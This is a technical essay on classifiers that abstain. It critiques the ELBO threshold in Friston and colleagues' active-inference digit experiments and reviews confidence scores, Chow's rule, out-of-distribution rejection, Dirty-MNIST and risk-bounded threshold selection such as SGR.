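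Friston and colleagues call their overall accuracy "unremarkable" compared with the 99% or more reached by the best machine learning methods, and they offer two explanations. The model has no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, whereas convolutional networks use this fact by applying the same small filters across the whole image. The model also learns the styles of each digit separately, so what it learns about slanted fours does not help with slanted nines.

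### A hierarchy of patches

*From pixels to planning* replaces the flat list of styles with a four-level model. Preprocessing enlarges each image to 32 by 32 pixels and divides it into blocks of about 4 by 4. Singular value decomposition, a standard compression method, then expresses each block as a mixture of a few basic patterns, and the weight of each pattern is rounded to one of seven values. Higher levels combine neighbouring blocks four at a time until a single state describes the whole image. The top level links these states to the ten digits.

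This structure was built from the first 13 images of each digit, on the assumption that there are about a dozen ways to write each one. At that stage the model was little more than a compressed store of 130 images, and it would have given most new images zero probability. So 1/16 was added to every count, and the model was shown the first 10,000 training images, once each and with their labels.

The model did not learn equally from all of them. It multiplied each image's contribution to the counts by a weight,

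$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-512\,\Delta I}},$$

where $\Delta I$ is the change in mutual information that the contribution would cause. A gain of 0.01 nats gives a weight of 0.994 and a loss of 0.01 gives 0.006, so in practice the model either used an image or ignored it. A footnote in the 2024 preprint of *From pixels to planning* puts the share it used at about 20%, or roughly 2,000 images. Learning levelled off after about 5,000 of the 10,000.

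The resulting classifier was right on 95.1% of all images. Splitting the images at the median ELBO, −13.85 nats, gave an accuracy of 99.8% in the upper half. The median is much closer to zero than the hundreds of nats usual for pixels because this model scores coded patterns, so it doesn't indicate what threshold would suit any other model.

The scale is also narrow. The paper describes an ELBO of −16 or less as very low, and that threshold is only about two nats below the median. Small errors in the bound could therefore matter. In the previous section's example, treating class and style as independent lowered the bound for an ambiguous image by 0.69 nats, about a third of the distance from the median to the threshold.

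### What the median split costs

For every 1,000 images, the reported percentages work out as follows:

| | Images | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half by ELBO (answered) | 500 | 499 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Lower half by ELBO (declined) | 500 | 452 | 48 | 90.4% |
| All images | 1,000 | 951 | 49 | 95.1% |

On these images, low ELBOs and mistakes clearly went together. Declining the 500 images with the lowest ELBOs left one error among the answers, while declining 500 at random would leave 24 or 25 on average. If the ELBO were unrelated to errors, the chance of at most one of the 49 errors falling in the half with higher ELBOs would be less than one in ten trillion.

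However, the classifier withholds far more right answers than wrong ones, 452 compared with 48. A person who checks every image it declines would look at about ten for each mistake caught.

The choice of threshold accounts for most of the withheld right answers. Declining half the images withholds at least 451 right answers with any score, because only 49 answers are wrong. At the median, the ELBO is within one image of the best possible result. But the median split is a poor test of the score, since a mediocre score could do nearly as well.

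Accuracy at a higher coverage would be more informative than accuracy at the median. Suppose the classifier answers on 900 of the 1,000 images. If the 48 errors in the lower half are spread evenly, about 39 errors remain among the answers, and the error rate is 4.4%, only slightly lower than if it answered on every image. If all 48 are among the 100 images with the lowest ELBOs, one error remains, and the error rate is 0.1%. Accuracy at the median is 99.8% in both cases. The authors plot accuracy over a range of thresholds but give figures only for the median.

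### New images or training images?

*From pixels to planning* reports performance on "the subsequent 1,000 (unseen test) images" in its main text, but the caption of the figure that plots these results refers to "the 10,000 training images". The caption for the examples of misclassified digits also calls them training images. The mismatch appears in both the 2024 preprint and the June 2025 journal version.

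The 2023 experiment has the same problem. Friston and colleagues write in the text that they classified 10,000 test images, but in the caption they attribute the results to the 20,480 digits that the model had learned from.

The 99.8% accuracy in the upper half reflects one error if there were 1,000 images and ten if there were 10,000, so the estimate is much less precise with 1,000. The coverage behind the 100% figure is also uncertain. If "few thousand" means 3,000, for example, the classifier answered on 30% of the images if they were the 10,000 test images, but only 15% if they were 20,480 training images.

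A more serious concern is that a model may give a training image a high ELBO because it has stored that image. Suppose a style in the count model is based on one training image and every pixel is fully on or off. Under the formula in the later model's code, each pixel that matches the stored image lowers the score by 0.06 nats, and each mismatch lowers it by 2.89. The training image matches at every pixel, so a new digit by the same writer that differs in ten pixels scores 28 nats lower, although it may be just as legible. The model has also learned from the training images' labels, so it is more likely to classify those images correctly.

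If the captions are right, both sets of results are probably too favourable. The bias should be smaller in the later experiment, where about four-fifths of the 10,000 images contributed almost nothing to the counts.

### Missing comparisons

Neither experiment compares the ELBO with another confidence score. The obvious candidate is the class posterior, which the same model already computes to choose a digit. The published figures are not enough to tell whether ranking the images by posterior would also leave one error in the upper half. If it would, the ELBO adds nothing at that coverage.

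The authors also tested the classifier only on MNIST, where every image is a digit. They interpret the ELBO as evidence that an image was generated by some digit, and describe images with low ELBOs as "ambiguous or difficult to classify". A real test of that interpretation would include letters, scribbles or photographs. It would also have to separate ambiguous digits from merely unusual ones, which the median split does not do.

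*From pixels to planning* calls the classifier's accuracy "state-of-the-art", but only on a "self-selected subset" of the test images. This qualification matters when comparing the classifier with ordinary networks, because the model itself determined which images counted. An ordinary network with 99.1% accuracy answers all 1,000 images in a set of that size and makes nine errors.

For a fair comparison, the network should also be allowed to decline half the images, using its softmax response. It would match the hierarchical model if eight of its nine errors fell in the less confident half. Even if it declined images at random, it would make only four or five errors on the 500 it answered. The 99.8% figure shows that abstaining helped this classifier a great deal, but it does not show that the classifier is competitive.

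### The case for not benchmarking

The authors anticipate this objection. "This is not a machine learning paper", they write, because active inference, the theory they work in, aims to maximise model evidence. They therefore decline to benchmark their examples on performance or accuracy. They do argue that evidence and accuracy go together, and they claim that their methods need less data.

Log evidence can be split into a fit term and a complexity term. When a trained model scores new data without learning from them, its parameters do not change, so the complexity term for the parameters vanishes and only the fit remains. A model with high evidence should therefore predict new data well if those data come from the same distribution as the training data. The paper concludes that log evidence and test accuracy are equivalent on average.

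This is reasonable if "accuracy" means fit, as they use it, but not if it means the share of digits classified correctly. Much of an image's log probability comes from pixels that are similar for several digits, so modelling them better does little to separate a four from a nine. For example, the pruning step in the 2023 experiment gained about 2,800 nats of evidence but only two more correct answers per 10,000 images.

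The claim about data is more plausible, but the paper does not test it. The hierarchical model saw 10,000 images once each and used about 2,000, while an ordinary network typically makes many passes through all 60,000 MNIST training images. The paper describes the advantage in sample efficiency as "self-evident". One way to test this would have been to train an ordinary network on the same 10,000 images, or on the 2,000 that the model selected. Selection also reduced only the number of images the model learned from, not the number that needed labels, because the model received every image's label before selecting which to use.

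Friston and colleagues similarly claim that their simulations used an order of magnitude fewer training examples than is typical in machine learning. This is an exaggeration for the digits, because the 20,480 images used are about a third of the MNIST training set. The learning was not fast either, taking about an hour for 10,000 digits.

*From pixels to planning* acknowledges a drawback of this kind of efficiency. A model built from few examples is "brittle", in that it does not recognise events it has not met before. A reject option could reduce the problem, since unfamiliar handwriting ought to receive a low ELBO, so that the classifier abstains instead of making an error. Even then, the classifier would answer less often for people whose handwriting was missing from its training images.

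### The 2026 reimplementation

The Python translation by Zaghw and colleagues does not resolve these questions. They report reproducing three demonstrations from SPM, the software package that contains the original Matlab routines, but they do not describe reproducing the digit experiment. They ran the Matlab and Python versions on the same inputs and required most numbers to agree to within one part in ten million.

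Such a test can find mistakes in the translation, but it cannot show that the original method works well. Zaghw and colleagues say that their tests show fidelity to the SPM code, "not independent validation" of the framework, and that the translation shares that code's approximations of the equations. They name benchmarking against task-specific baselines as a natural next step. The team is not independent either, since Friston and Lancelot Da Costa co-wrote this paper and both papers on digits.

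A useful benchmark on the digits would be fairly simple to run, because the SPM routines are public. Someone could train the hierarchical model as described, run it on the 10,000 official MNIST test images, and record the predicted digit, true digit, ELBO and class posterior for each. The results would show whether the 99.8% holds for new images, and whether thresholding the class posterior would have done just as well.

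## Choosing the score: unlikely images and ambiguous images

A generative classifier computes several numbers that could serve as its confidence score, and they measure different things. *From pixels to planning* distinguishes inferring which digit an image shows from inferring whether the image can be classified at all. The classifier can use the class posterior for the first and the ELBO for the second.

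We call an image unlikely if its total evidence is low, meaning that the model seldom produces anything like it, and ambiguous if two or more classes have similar posterior probabilities. An image can have either property alone, as with a legible seven in a rare style (unlikely) or a common scrawl halfway between a four and a nine (ambiguous).

### The candidate scores

In the table, $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $y_2$ is the class with the next-highest evidence. In practice, an ELBO replaces each evidence.

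| Score | Formula | Confidence is low when |
|---|---|---|
| Total evidence | $\log p(x)$ | the image is improbable under the whole model |
| Evidence of the predicted class | $\log p(x \mid \hat y)$ | the image is improbable even under the chosen class |
| Top posterior | $p(\hat y \mid x)$ | other classes hold much of the probability |
| Evidence gap | $\log p(x \mid \hat y) - \log p(x \mid y_2)$ | the runner-up explains the image almost as well |
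| Posterior entropy | $-\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x)$ | the entropy is high, because many classes share the probability |

Total evidence detects unlikely images, and the last three scores detect ambiguous ones. The evidence of the predicted class mixes the two, since by Bayes' rule

$$\log p(x \mid \hat y) = \log p(x) + \log p(\hat y \mid x) - \log p(\hat y).$$

With ten equally common classes, the last term is constant and the middle term lies between −2.30 and 0. So if total evidence varies by hundreds of nats between images, ranking images by the predicted class's evidence gives almost the same order as ranking them by total evidence. The choice between the two scores could matter in the hierarchical digit model, where a "very low" ELBO is only about two nats below the median.

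The three posterior scores can also disagree with one another. Suppose all classes are equally common and three images have these posteriors:

| Image | Posterior | Top posterior | Gap (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.40, and 0.10 for each of six classes | 0.40 | 1.39 | 1.75 |
| C | 0.60, and 0.05 for each of eight classes | 0.60 | 2.48 | 1.50 |

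If the posteriors are correct, the top posterior is the probability that the classifier's answer is right, so C deserves the most trust and B the least. Ranking by the gap instead places B above A, and ranking by entropy places A above C. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) proves that the gap is as good as the top posterior when the classes below the top two have negligible probability, but B and C don't meet that condition.

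A compensating advantage of the gap is that it ranks images in the same order even if every log evidence is wrong by the same factor, whereas the ranking by top posterior can change when there are more than two classes. Diffusion classifiers that average over steps instead of summing have this problem of scale. The idea of using the gap is old. In *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012) trace several rules that compare the two largest class scores by their difference or ratio.

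### Two overlapping classes

A one-dimensional example shows how poorly evidence can detect ambiguity. Suppose two classes are equally common, and each "image" is a single number $x$. In both classes, $x$ is normally distributed with variance 1, but the mean is −1 in one class and +1 in the other. The classifier picks the class whose mean has the same sign as $x$.

| $x$ | Total evidence (density) | Top posterior |
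|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.9997 |

At $x = 0$ the two classes are equally likely, so the classifier can only guess, yet the density is highest there because both classes often produce values near zero. At $x = 4$ the classifier is almost certainly right, but the value is rare. As an evidence threshold rises from zero, it therefore rejects the reliable answer at $x = 4$ before the guess at $x = 0$.

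With no abstention, the classifier is wrong 15.9% of the time. If it answers on only half of the inputs, the error rate depends entirely on the score:

| Score | Inputs accepted at 50% coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total evidence | $x$ between −1.05 and 1.05 | 27.7% |
| Evidence of the predicted class | distance from zero between 0.43 and 1.57 | 14.2% |
| Top posterior | distance from zero above 1.05 | 4.0% |

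This classifier performs worse when it abstains on images with low total evidence than when it never abstains. The model is exactly right here, so a loose bound or poor training can't explain this.

The outcome changes if the classes are further apart. With means of −4 and +4, the density is 0.0001 at zero and 0.2 at either mean. Ambiguous inputs are then also unlikely, so an evidence threshold removes them early, along with harmless extreme values such as $x = 8$. How well evidence detects ambiguity therefore depends on whether data are sparse between the classes. Handwritten digits may be closer to this second case, since most people try to write legibly. That would help explain why accuracy rose so steeply with the ELBO.

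The vocabulary in the digit work is misleading. *From pixels to planning* calls images with low evidence ambiguous because they have little chance of coming from the class of digits, but that makes them unlikely. Friston and colleagues use a better term in the 2023 paper, where they describe their threshold as a way to "triage unlikely images". In active inference, "ambiguity" is also a technical term for how unpredictable outcomes remain once their causes are known. Because this quantity is an average over outcomes, it does not show whether a particular image could be a four or a nine.

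### Chow's rule

The top posterior did best in the example for a general reason, which goes back to Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Suppose an error costs 10, an abstention costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. If the top posterior is $p$, answering costs $10(1-p)$ on average. This exceeds 1 when $p$ is below 0.9, so the classifier should abstain below 0.9 and answer above it. In general, Chow's rule is to abstain when

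$$\max_y p(y \mid x) < 1 - t, \qquad t = \frac{\text{cost of abstaining}}{\text{cost of an error}}.$$

The decision on one image does not affect the loss on another, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each image minimises the total expected loss. With ten classes, the highest posterior probability is at least 0.1, so the rule never abstains if the loss for abstaining is more than nine tenths of the loss for an error.

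The rule is also the best one for a fixed coverage. Suppose another rule answers on an image with a top posterior of 0.7 and abstains on an equally common image with a top posterior of 0.8. Answering on the second image instead of the first keeps coverage the same and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.1. Any rule can be improved this way unless it accepts images in order of their top posterior, from highest to lowest.

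With these penalties for errors and abstentions, the classifier for the two overlapping classes should abstain when $x$ is within 1.10 of zero. It then answers on 48% of inputs, gets 3.7% of those wrong, and has an average penalty of 0.70 per input, compared with 1.59 if it always answers. No threshold on the total evidence does better than abstaining on every input, which has a penalty of 1.00. This is because answering reduces the average penalty only when the error rate is below 10%, and the error rate on the inputs accepted by any such threshold is at least 15.9%.

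All of this assumes that the posteriors are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a 2000 study using remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the posteriors contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a reported 0.95 means 95% for threes but only 85% for eights, a single threshold accepts too many eights. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) goes further and calls the rule inappropriate for estimated scores. That warning is fair for the formula $1 - t$ but too strong for the ranking, because uniformly overconfident posteriors can still put images in the right order, and then only the threshold needs correcting.

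If the digit models were correct, no score, including the ELBO, could beat their top posterior probability on MNIST. An argument for using the evidence instead must therefore rely on errors in the posterior or on images that belong to no known class.

### Ambiguity rejection and distance rejection

Earlier researchers had already separated the two reasons for abstaining. According to Le Capitaine and Frélicot, Dubuisson and Masson first proposed in 1993 to reject outliers by thresholding the mixture density, which is the same as the total evidence. They called this distance rejection and contrasted it with the ambiguity rejection that Chow had studied. Their procedure checks the density first, then applies a rule like Chow's to the inputs that pass.

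In the overlapping-class example, suppose the classifier requires a density of at least 0.01 and a top posterior of at least 0.9. It then answers when the distance of $x$ from zero is between 1.10 and 3.45. Only 0.7% of inputs lie further out than 3.45, so the density check reduces coverage very little. The check is meant to reject inputs such as 20 or 50, which are implausible under both classes but would have a top posterior close to 1.

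Later authors kept the distinction but changed the names. Both the survey and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) use the term "novelty rejection" for what Dubuisson and Masson called "distance rejection". Hendrickx and colleagues also extend "ambiguity" to regions where the model cannot represent the true boundary between classes, such as when a straight line is fitted to a curved boundary, so an "ambiguous" image may be perfectly clear to a person.

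According to the survey, a probabilistic generative model can support both kinds of rejection, while an ordinary network supports only ambiguity rejection. But the generative model has to describe how all the features of an image relate to one another, which requires either a very large training set or strong assumptions. The usual assumption is that the features are independent, which distorts the posterior in particular.

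### When posteriors saturate

The 2023 digit model sums log probabilities over pixels, so small differences between two digits accumulate. If the log probability is higher under one digit than another by an average of 0.04 nats per pixel, the gap over 512 pixels is about 20 nats. The runner-up then has a posterior of about 2 in a billion, which is too extreme for a classifier that misreads 4% of digits.

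But neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other. Suppose pixels come in groups of ten that always match. The model counts ten separate pieces of evidence per group, although each group contains only one. A reported gap of 20 nats should then be 2 nats, and the posterior of the winning class should be 0.88 instead of 0.999999998.

Saturation distorts the ranking of images as well as the posterior values. In single-precision arithmetic, which is common on graphics cards, the top posterior rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17 nats. In double precision this happens at about 37 nats. All images beyond that point tie for the highest score, so no threshold can separate the misclassified ones from the correct ones.

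The simplest way to avoid ties is to rank images by the gap, which is not rounded, but the gap is still affected by the overcounting. A digit in thick strokes covers more pixels than the same digit in thin ones, so its gap may be larger even if it is no easier to read. Among images with gaps of 30 or 60 nats, the order may reflect such differences more than the chance of an error.

Low evidence can reveal a poor fit that the posterior and the gap both miss. When no stored style fits an image well, the classifier is choosing between bad explanations, and the winner may lead because of pixels that have little to do with which digit it is. The gap could still be large, but the total evidence would be low, correctly suggesting that the comparison is unreliable. This is the best argument for thresholding the ELBO on genuine digits, but it depends on the model lacking a style that fits some of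 them, so the ELBO would be less useful with a better model.

### Images of no known class

The second argument for using the evidence concerns foreign images, which belong to none of the listed classes but still receive posteriors that sum to one. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) analyse the case where test images include a class missing from training.

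Suppose a digit classifier is given an image whose true probabilities are 0.98 for the letter S, 0.019 for five and 0.001 for three. The classifier divides by the total for the classes it knows, so it assigns 0.95 to five. For another image, which is certainly a digit, it assigns 0.90 to five and 0.10 to three. Ranking the images by top posterior therefore places the probable S above the certain digit.

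Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the failure can be complete. In this setting, the best rule amounts to rejecting an image when its top posterior is above a level that varies from image to image, whereas Chow's rule rejects when the top posterior is low. Any fixed threshold on the top posterior makes the wrong decision for some class probabilities.

Total evidence is the natural signal to add, since a digit model ought to find a letter or a shoe improbable. It does not always do so, and some models give foreign images higher evidence than the images they trained on. There is also a gap in the theory behind a plain evidence threshold. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on testing one hypothesis against another, to show that the best test for foreign images is the ratio

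$$g(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of images from known classes and $p_{\text{out}}$ that of foreign images. The evidence supplies only the denominator. Thresholding it alone is equivalent to thresholding $g$ only if foreign images are spread evenly over all possible images. For 512 black-and-white pixels, an even spread gives every image a log probability of −355 nats. That describes random static reasonably well, but not letters, which have smooth strokes and plain backgrounds just as digits do.

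### Rules that combine both signals

If a classifier may meet both difficult digits and foreign images, it has to weigh two risks at once. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of abstaining on a known-class image and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of answering on a foreign one, with $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ left as the cost of an error on a known-class image. These costs also absorb how common foreign images are. Narasimhan and colleagues show that the best rule is to abstain when

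$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\Big(1 - \max_y p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\Big) + c_{\text{out}}\, g(x) > c_{\text{in}}.$$

The left side is the expected loss from answering and the right side is the loss from abstaining, both divided by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$. With $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, the formula reduces to Chow's rule. With $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$, errors on known classes add no loss, so the decision depends only on the density ratio.

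For example, the costs might be 0.05 for abstaining on a digit, 0.45 for answering on a foreign image and 0.50 for misreading a digit. If $g$ is practically zero, the classifier abstains when the top posterior is below 0.9, as in the earlier cost example. If the top posterior is 1, it abstains when $g$ exceeds one ninth. In between, the two risks add up. An image with a top posterior of 0.91 and $g = 0.10$ would pass either check on its own, but the expected cost of answering is 0.09, well above 0.05, so the classifier should abstain.

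The two-step procedure of Dubuisson and Masson accepts that image because it rejects only when one of the checks fails. Separate checks do have the practical advantage of showing why the classifier abstained. A reviewer might look more closely at an ambiguous digit, and send a foreign image back as the wrong kind of document.

In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) fix the share of known-class images that the classifier must accept, then minimise a weighted sum of the selective risk and the share of foreign images accepted. The best rule is again a threshold on the chance of error plus a multiple of $g$. On a plot of these two quantities, a straight line separates the accepted images from the rejected ones. A score built for only one purpose, such as a top posterior or a detector of foreign images, is therefore not optimal in general. Neither is SIRC, an earlier heuristic that combines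 two scores through a curved boundary, although Franc and colleagues confirm that it works well in practice.

They also prove that no method trained only on images of known classes can get arbitrarily close to the best rule for every possible kind of foreign image. A method also needs either assumptions about foreign images or examples of them. Their own method uses unlabelled images, some known and some foreign, recorded while the classifier is in use, and it outperformed the alternatives they tested. An evidence threshold instead relies on the assumption that foreign images are evenly spread.

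The formula contains $g$ itself, not its logarithm, so large differences in log evidence can have almost no effect on the score. Suppose two digits have log evidences of −100 and −150 nats, and foreign images are evenly spread at −355. Then $g$ is $e^{-255}$ for the first and $e^{-205}$ for the second. Both are effectively zero, so the rule ranks the two digits by posterior alone despite the 50-nat difference. If the model is right, the evidence threshold should therefore be low enough that few genuine digits fall below it. Thresholding at the median, as in the digit experiment, marks half of all digits as suspect.

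To justify such a high threshold, evidence must predict errors that the posterior misses. Heng and Soh's approach fits this situation, because it does not require the classifier's model to be right. They apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to the distribution $p_c$ of images that the classifier gets right and the distribution $p_w$ of those it gets wrong, and conclude that the ideal score is their ratio. By Bayes' rule,

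$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} = \frac{P(\text{right} \mid x)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid x)} \times \text{constant}.$$

The probability of the image itself cancels out. The score should include evidence only to the extent that it helps predict whether the classifier's answer is right. An image that belongs to none of the classifier's classes needs no special treatment, since any answer to it is wrong.

Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from an ordinary network's internal features. One version measures how much closer a new image lies to training images that the network classified correctly than to those it got wrong. Another uses the average position and spread of each group. They also add such a distance score to the top-two gap, with an adjustable weight. They report that their methods consistently beat existing ones, including when the test images differ in style from the training images. But the estimates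 need examples of the network's mistakes, and a network that has nearly memorised its training set makes few mistakes on it.

The same idea would be easy to apply to a generative classifier. One could use labelled images held out from training to fit a logistic regression that predicts from the gap and the total evidence whether the classifier's answer is right. If the weight on the evidence is near zero, the evidence adds little information beyond the gap. If the weight is clearly positive, thresholding a combination of the two is better than thresholding either one alone.

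### Ambiguous digits as a test

MNIST contains few ambiguous digits and no foreign images, so testing a score on it cannot show which of the two the score detects. To distinguish them, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) introduces Dirty-MNIST, which combines MNIST with Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of synthetic digits that have more than one plausible label. The foreign images come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

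Mukhoti and colleagues made the ambiguous digits by training a VAE on MNIST and sampling new images from it, some at random and some by blending the codes of real digits. They then ran five small networks on each sample. If the networks' predictions differed, the sample was probably unlike anything in their training data, and the researchers discarded it. They kept samples for which the predictions matched and rated several digits as plausible. They wanted images that a person would recognise as digits without being sure which ones.

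They then trained a network on Dirty-MNIST and compared the entropy of its class probabilities with a total evidence score computed from its internal features instead of pixels. To compute this score, they fitted one Gaussian distribution per class and averaged over the classes. Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but it did not reliably detect clothing, which received high, low and intermediate values. The feature evidence separated clothing from digits, though its values for clear and ambiguous digits overlapped.

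The feature evidence worked only with a network built to keep different inputs apart in its features. With two simpler networks, clothing and digits overlapped on this score too. The difference between the scores can also be hard to see on standard benchmarks, because they contain few ambiguous images. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and photographs of house numbers as the foreign images, feature evidence ranked a random known image above a random foreign one 97.9% of the time, compared with 94.4% for entropy.

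Confusing the two kinds of image had a larger effect when Mukhoti and colleagues used the scores to choose which images to label next. They started with 20 clear digits and a pool that contained 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. The network reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images when they chose images with low feature evidence, but peaked at about 50% when they chose images with high entropy. Choosing by entropy kept selecting ambiguous digits, whose class a label could not settle.

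They also give a reason not to take both scores from one model. A mixture with one component per class may be unable to provide the best density and the best posteriors at once, because each can require different parameters. In one of their illustrations, a mixture fitted to images and labels together assigns no ambiguity to an ambiguous point. They therefore take the posterior from the network's softmax and the density from the Gaussians. This qualifies the survey's point that a generative model can do both jobs, since it may not do them equally well.

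*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still uses the same three sets of images to tell the two sources of uncertainty apart. They would suit the ELBO too, provided one digit model is trained with the ambiguous images and another without them. Mukhoti and colleagues included ambiguous digits in training, which made them typical by design. A model trained only on clean MNIST might give them low evidence, and its ELBO would then appear to detect ambiguity when it was detecting novelty. Comparing the two models would separate these explanations.

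## Setting the threshold

A confidence score ranks images, but someone still has to decide how far down the ranking the classifier should answer. One way is to assign a penalty to abstaining, as Chow's rule does. Another is to set a maximum selective risk and answer on as many images as that allows. A third is to fix the coverage, perhaps because reviewers have time to check half of the images. The median split in the digit experiment fixed the coverage.

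### Cost, risk or coverage

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies abstention in language models that solve mathematics problems. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a set value in between for abstaining. The model stops working on a problem when its expected reward falls below the value of abstaining, so changing that value adjusts the trade-off between accuracy and abstention. On a set of olympiad problems, one small model got 16% right when it always answered. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right.

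A cost can be hard to choose, especially in medicine, and a maximum risk is often easier to agree on. Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, prove that the two formulations share the same optimal strategies, which put a threshold on the chance of error for each image. In the earlier example of two overlapping classes, the classifier answered when the chance of error was below 10%, and 3.7% of its answers were wrong. Setting a maximum selective risk of 3.7% would have led to the same threshold. The selective risk is lower than the threshold because it is an average over all accepted images, most of which have a chance of error well below 10%.

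The formulations differ slightly when many images tie at the threshold. With a cost, it makes no difference whether the classifier accepts or rejects them. With a maximum risk, it may have to accept only some of them, chosen at random. Ties are rare for an ELBO but common for posteriors that round to 1.

Setting the threshold from a cost or a maximum risk requires labelled images, because an ELBO is not a probability of error and no formula converts either quantity into a threshold in nats. Setting it for a fixed coverage requires only unlabelled images. For 50% coverage, the threshold is their median score, but it does not guarantee any particular error rate.

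### Choosing on one set, reporting on another

The threshold is chosen on a validation set of labelled images, none of which should have been used in training. For each image, the score is recorded along with whether the prediction was right. The images are then sorted from the highest score to the lowest, and errors are counted cumulatively down the list. If the threshold has to meet a maximum risk, the simplest choice is the furthest point down the list where the running error rate is still within the limit. If it has to minimise a cost, the choice is the point with the lowest total cost. The score at the chosen point becomes the threshold, and the coverage and selective risk to report are then measured on a separate test set.

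Reporting the validation figures instead would make the classifier look better than it is, because a search favours thresholds that did well by chance. Suppose a score is useless and the classifier is wrong on 5% of images at every level of the score. There is still a 36% chance that the 20 highest-scoring images contain no errors, and a search for perfect accuracy would then find it at low coverage. Searching over many thresholds gives many chances for such a result.

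A median split fixed in advance is much less prone to this problem, because the threshold is chosen without the labels. The errors in the upper half are then an ordinary sample of the errors to expect there. This advantage disappears if researchers try several splits and report the best. Fixing the split in advance also doesn't help if the model has already learned from the images, which the captions in *From pixels to planning* suggest was the case there.

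### How far the digit result could be off

Even a fairly drawn sample can contain unusually few errors by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) explains why the exact calculation is simple. At a fixed threshold, the classifier either rejects an image, accepts it and classifies it correctly, or accepts it and misclassifies it. If the images are independent draws from the same source, every accepted image has the same probability of being misclassified, which is the selective risk. The number of errors $k$ among $n$ accepted images therefore follows a binomial distribution.

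An upper bound $b$ on the selective risk is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true risk were $b$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the method gives a bound below the true risk in at most 5% of samples. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and it requires no assumption about how good the score is.

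With the threshold at the median, the accepted upper half had an observed error rate of 0.2%, which could be one error in 500 images or ten in 5,000. One error in 500 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.95% on the error rate, so the accuracy could plausibly be as low as 99.05%. Ten errors in 5,000 give an upper bound of 0.34%. Neither bound applies to new digits if the model was trained on these images.

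A sample of 500 was too small to establish a risk of 0.2%. Even with no errors, the bound would be 0.60%, and lowering it to 0.2% would take 1,497 answers without an error.

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

The binomial bound holds for one threshold chosen without looking at the errors. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) extends it to a threshold found by searching. The paper's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a maximum risk and a permitted failure probability $\delta$. It sorts the validation images by confidence and tries the middle image's score as the threshold. If the upper bound on the risk is below the maximum, the algorithm moves towards higher coverage, and otherwise towards lower. Each step halves the remaining range, so 1,000 images take ten steps and 10,000 take fourteen.

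Since any of these steps could produce a bound that is too low by chance, SGR divides $\delta$ by the number of steps. With ten steps and an overall $\delta$ of 5%, each bound may fail only 0.5% of the time. The last column below shows the price of this correction, for validation sets twice the size of the accepted sample:

| Errors among accepted images | Bound, threshold fixed in advance | Bound with the search correction |
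|---|---|---|
| 0 in 500 | 0.60% | 1.05% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.95% | 1.48% |
| 10 in 5,000 | 0.34% | 0.44% |

The proof assumes each threshold was fixed in advance. In a binary search, the errors at one threshold determine the next one, and the proof does not fully cover this case. Checking a grid of thresholds chosen in advance, and dividing $\delta$ by the size of the grid, avoids the problem.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR with the softmax response as the score and $\delta = 0.001$. They chose the threshold on half of each validation set and measured the results on the other half:

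| Images | Maximum risk | Risk on the other half | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.64% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10% | 9.88% | 65.0% |

The risk stayed within the limit every time, but the published bounds look too tight. For the 1% limit on CIFAR-10, the algorithm accepted about 3,900 images with about 31 errors, and the paper gives a bound of 0.99%. Solving the equation above with these counts and $\delta = 0.001$ gives about 1.3%, or 1.5% with the correction for the search. These counts therefore do not support a guarantee of the 1% limit with 99.9% probability.

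When the classifier is weak, such a guarantee can require rejecting almost every input. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, applied SGR to identifying molecules from their mass spectra, again with $\delta = 0.001$ and the test data split in half. When they allowed a risk of 50% and counted an answer as right if the true molecule was among the top 20 candidates, they could keep up to 87% of the spectra. When only the top candidate counted, the model was right about 13% of the time, and SGR rejected nearly all of them. The risk on the second half was below the limit at every point they tested.

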